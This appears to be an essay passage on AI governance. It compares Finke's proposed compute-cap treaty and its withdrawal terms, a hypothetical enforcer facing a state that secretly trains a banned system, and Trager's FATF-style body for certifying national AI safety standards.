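Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such an agreement might end. He assumes that NATO's members and China cap the computing power used to train an AI, and that some less capable countries stay out. The signatories can't physically stop one another from cheating, so the main penalty is a worse reputation.

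Finke considers accuracy the most important requirement, meaning that the cap should loosen only when the danger has passed. He ranks preserving the signatories' sovereignty second, because a state with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. These aims conflict. The usual exit clause lets a state leave by citing extraordinary events, which preserves much of its sovereignty but allows it to leave while the danger is as great as ever. An agreement with no exit is more accurate but preserves less sovereignty.

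He recommends a compromise in which the agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when it was safe to loosen the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could also leave early with four months' notice.

Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest large AI data centre so far took about that long to build. If an outsider suddenly got enough chips to compete, the signatories could leave the agreement and start training before the outsider finished building a data centre. The notice period therefore protects the signatories from an outsider more than from each other. If China gave notice, the United States could do the same the next day, and both would be free to resume training four months later. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's,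 so the United States would probably resume with a lead. A longer notice period would give diplomats more time to prevent both countries from resuming, but it would also give an outsider more time to catch up.

A fixed term has a similar problem. Developers who expected the agreement to end after five years could spend the last months preparing for a sprint, and would then lobby against renewing it.

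If there were no dangerous outsider, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The naval treaty only weakly supports his position, because it allowed parties to withdraw with two years' notice, and Japan did.

Leaving out an exit clause also does not fully prevent withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw if the parties meant to allow it or if the nature of the treaty implies such a right. It may also cite an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, though the conditions are strict. Finke thinks an outsider's progress in AI might meet them. The UN Charter has no exit clause, yet Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving. It came back the following year,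 and the other members treated it as if it had only stopped attending.

A treaty can make leaving unlawful, but only an enforcer could make it impossible. This matters more when more countries have to stay. If each essential party independently has a 3% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all of them remain after ten years is 0.97^20, or about 54%, with two parties and 0.97^50, or about 22%, with five. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had two parties, lasted 30 years. That was long enough to be useful for missile defence, but it would be too short for a ban that must never lapse.

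### A founder trains a banned system in secret

Suppose five states set up an enforcer, and one of them, A, secretly starts training a system that their agreement bans. The training will take 90 days. On day 30 the enforcer detects that a supposedly idle factory is using as much electricity as a small city.

If A has a veto, the enforcer reports the factory to the founders and asks permission to shut it down. A replies that the factory makes aluminium, offers a tour in ten weeks, and vetoes any action before then. The training finishes on day 90. The other founders can still impose sanctions or sabotage the site, as they could have without an enforcer, and they now have better evidence. If A's veto also covers inspections, they may not have that evidence.

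The veto could undermine the ban long before day 30. The other founders know from the start that A could cheat and that the enforcer could not stop it, so each has a reason to run a secret project as insurance. A might start its own project because it expects them to do this, and the ban could then fail without anyone casting a veto.

If A has no veto, the enforcer disables the factory's computers on day 31. If the enforcer is right, it has stopped a great power from doing something that power considered vital, which no international body has done by force. But A may have a second, undiscovered site. A may also have nuclear weapons and could treat the shutdown as an act of war.

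The enforcer could also make mistakes, and if cheating is rare, many of the sites it flags could be innocent. Suppose 1% of the sites it checks hide a banned project, and it flags 95% of those and 2% of the innocent sites. Out of 10,000 sites, it would flag 95 guilty ones and 198 innocent ones. If it shut down every site it flagged, about two-thirds of them would be innocent.

If a second check had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent of the first's, the two checks together would flag about 90 guilty sites and only 4 innocent ones. Human inspectors might provide this second check, but another copy of the same AI would not, because it would tend to make the same mistakes. If the inspectors needed two weeks, the enforcer could still act by day 45, halfway through the training.

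A government worried about mistaken attacks therefore has a good argument for a second check, but not for a veto. If A still insisted on a veto after the others offered it a second check, they should suspect that it had another reason. It might expect its rivals to capture the enforcer, or it might want to keep the option of building the system, and the others could not easily tell which.

### Starting with a standards body

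The political scientist Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, thinks there is little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, published in Greek translation as Trager (2026), *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, he proposes an international body that would set safety standards but have no inspectors. Governments would write the standards into their own laws. The body would certify the countries that did so, name those that didn't, and ask its members to trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards.

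The standards could, for example, require companies to accept outside safety tests, report AI incidents, or closely supervise any AI system that designs its successor. Because laws are public, the body could easily check whether a country had adopted the standards without a visit. It could learn more from companies that rent out computing power and from developers that agreed to share information.

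The idea builds on a proposal by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) to certify whole countries instead of companies. One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The leaders of the G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so nobody had to ratify a treaty. FATF judges whether a country's laws and regulators are good enough, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Banks then avoid those countries for fear of fines or of losing access to dollars. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks.

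Trager says governments could set up a similar body for AI within months. Its members would have leverage because making advanced chips depends on machines from the Netherlands, optical equipment from Germany, memory from South Korea, and materials from Japan and Taiwan. He thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes a Project Syndicate commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could add to the pressure by making access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits.

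This proposal requires much less of a great power than any of the enforcers would. The United States would write and enforce its own laws, as Kratsios wants. It would still have to accept an international body's judgment of those laws, which he might well call global governance. But unlike a night watchman, the body could begin without American consent.

The main objection is that such a body can't stop a great power, and FATF's record supports this. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for failing to reveal who really owns American companies. In January 2021, perhaps partly because of this criticism, Congress enacted a law requiring companies to report their owners from 2024. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies. FATF has never put the United States on either list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist Russia in the next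 two years, although Ukraine repeatedly asked it to. The black list in those years consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

Another reason trade restrictions would be hard to use against the United States is that South Korea and Japan depend on it for their defence, and Taiwan relies on it for weapons. They are therefore unlikely to cut off its supply of chip-making materials or memory. They could more easily cut off China's supply, but China already faces American limits on advanced chips and would probably see the new body as another way of imposing them. The body would then put more pressure on China, which trails in AI, than on the United States, which leads.

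Trager's body would also miss the secret factory. State A could pass excellent laws against training dangerous systems and get its certificate while its own army trained one. Companies that rent out computing power would have nothing to report, because the army would own its chips. The body is better suited to preventing companies from losing control of systems that their governments never planned to use as weapons, which was the problem behind most of the AI incidents of 2026. Governments have their own reasons to prevent that and might even welcome guidance on how to do so.
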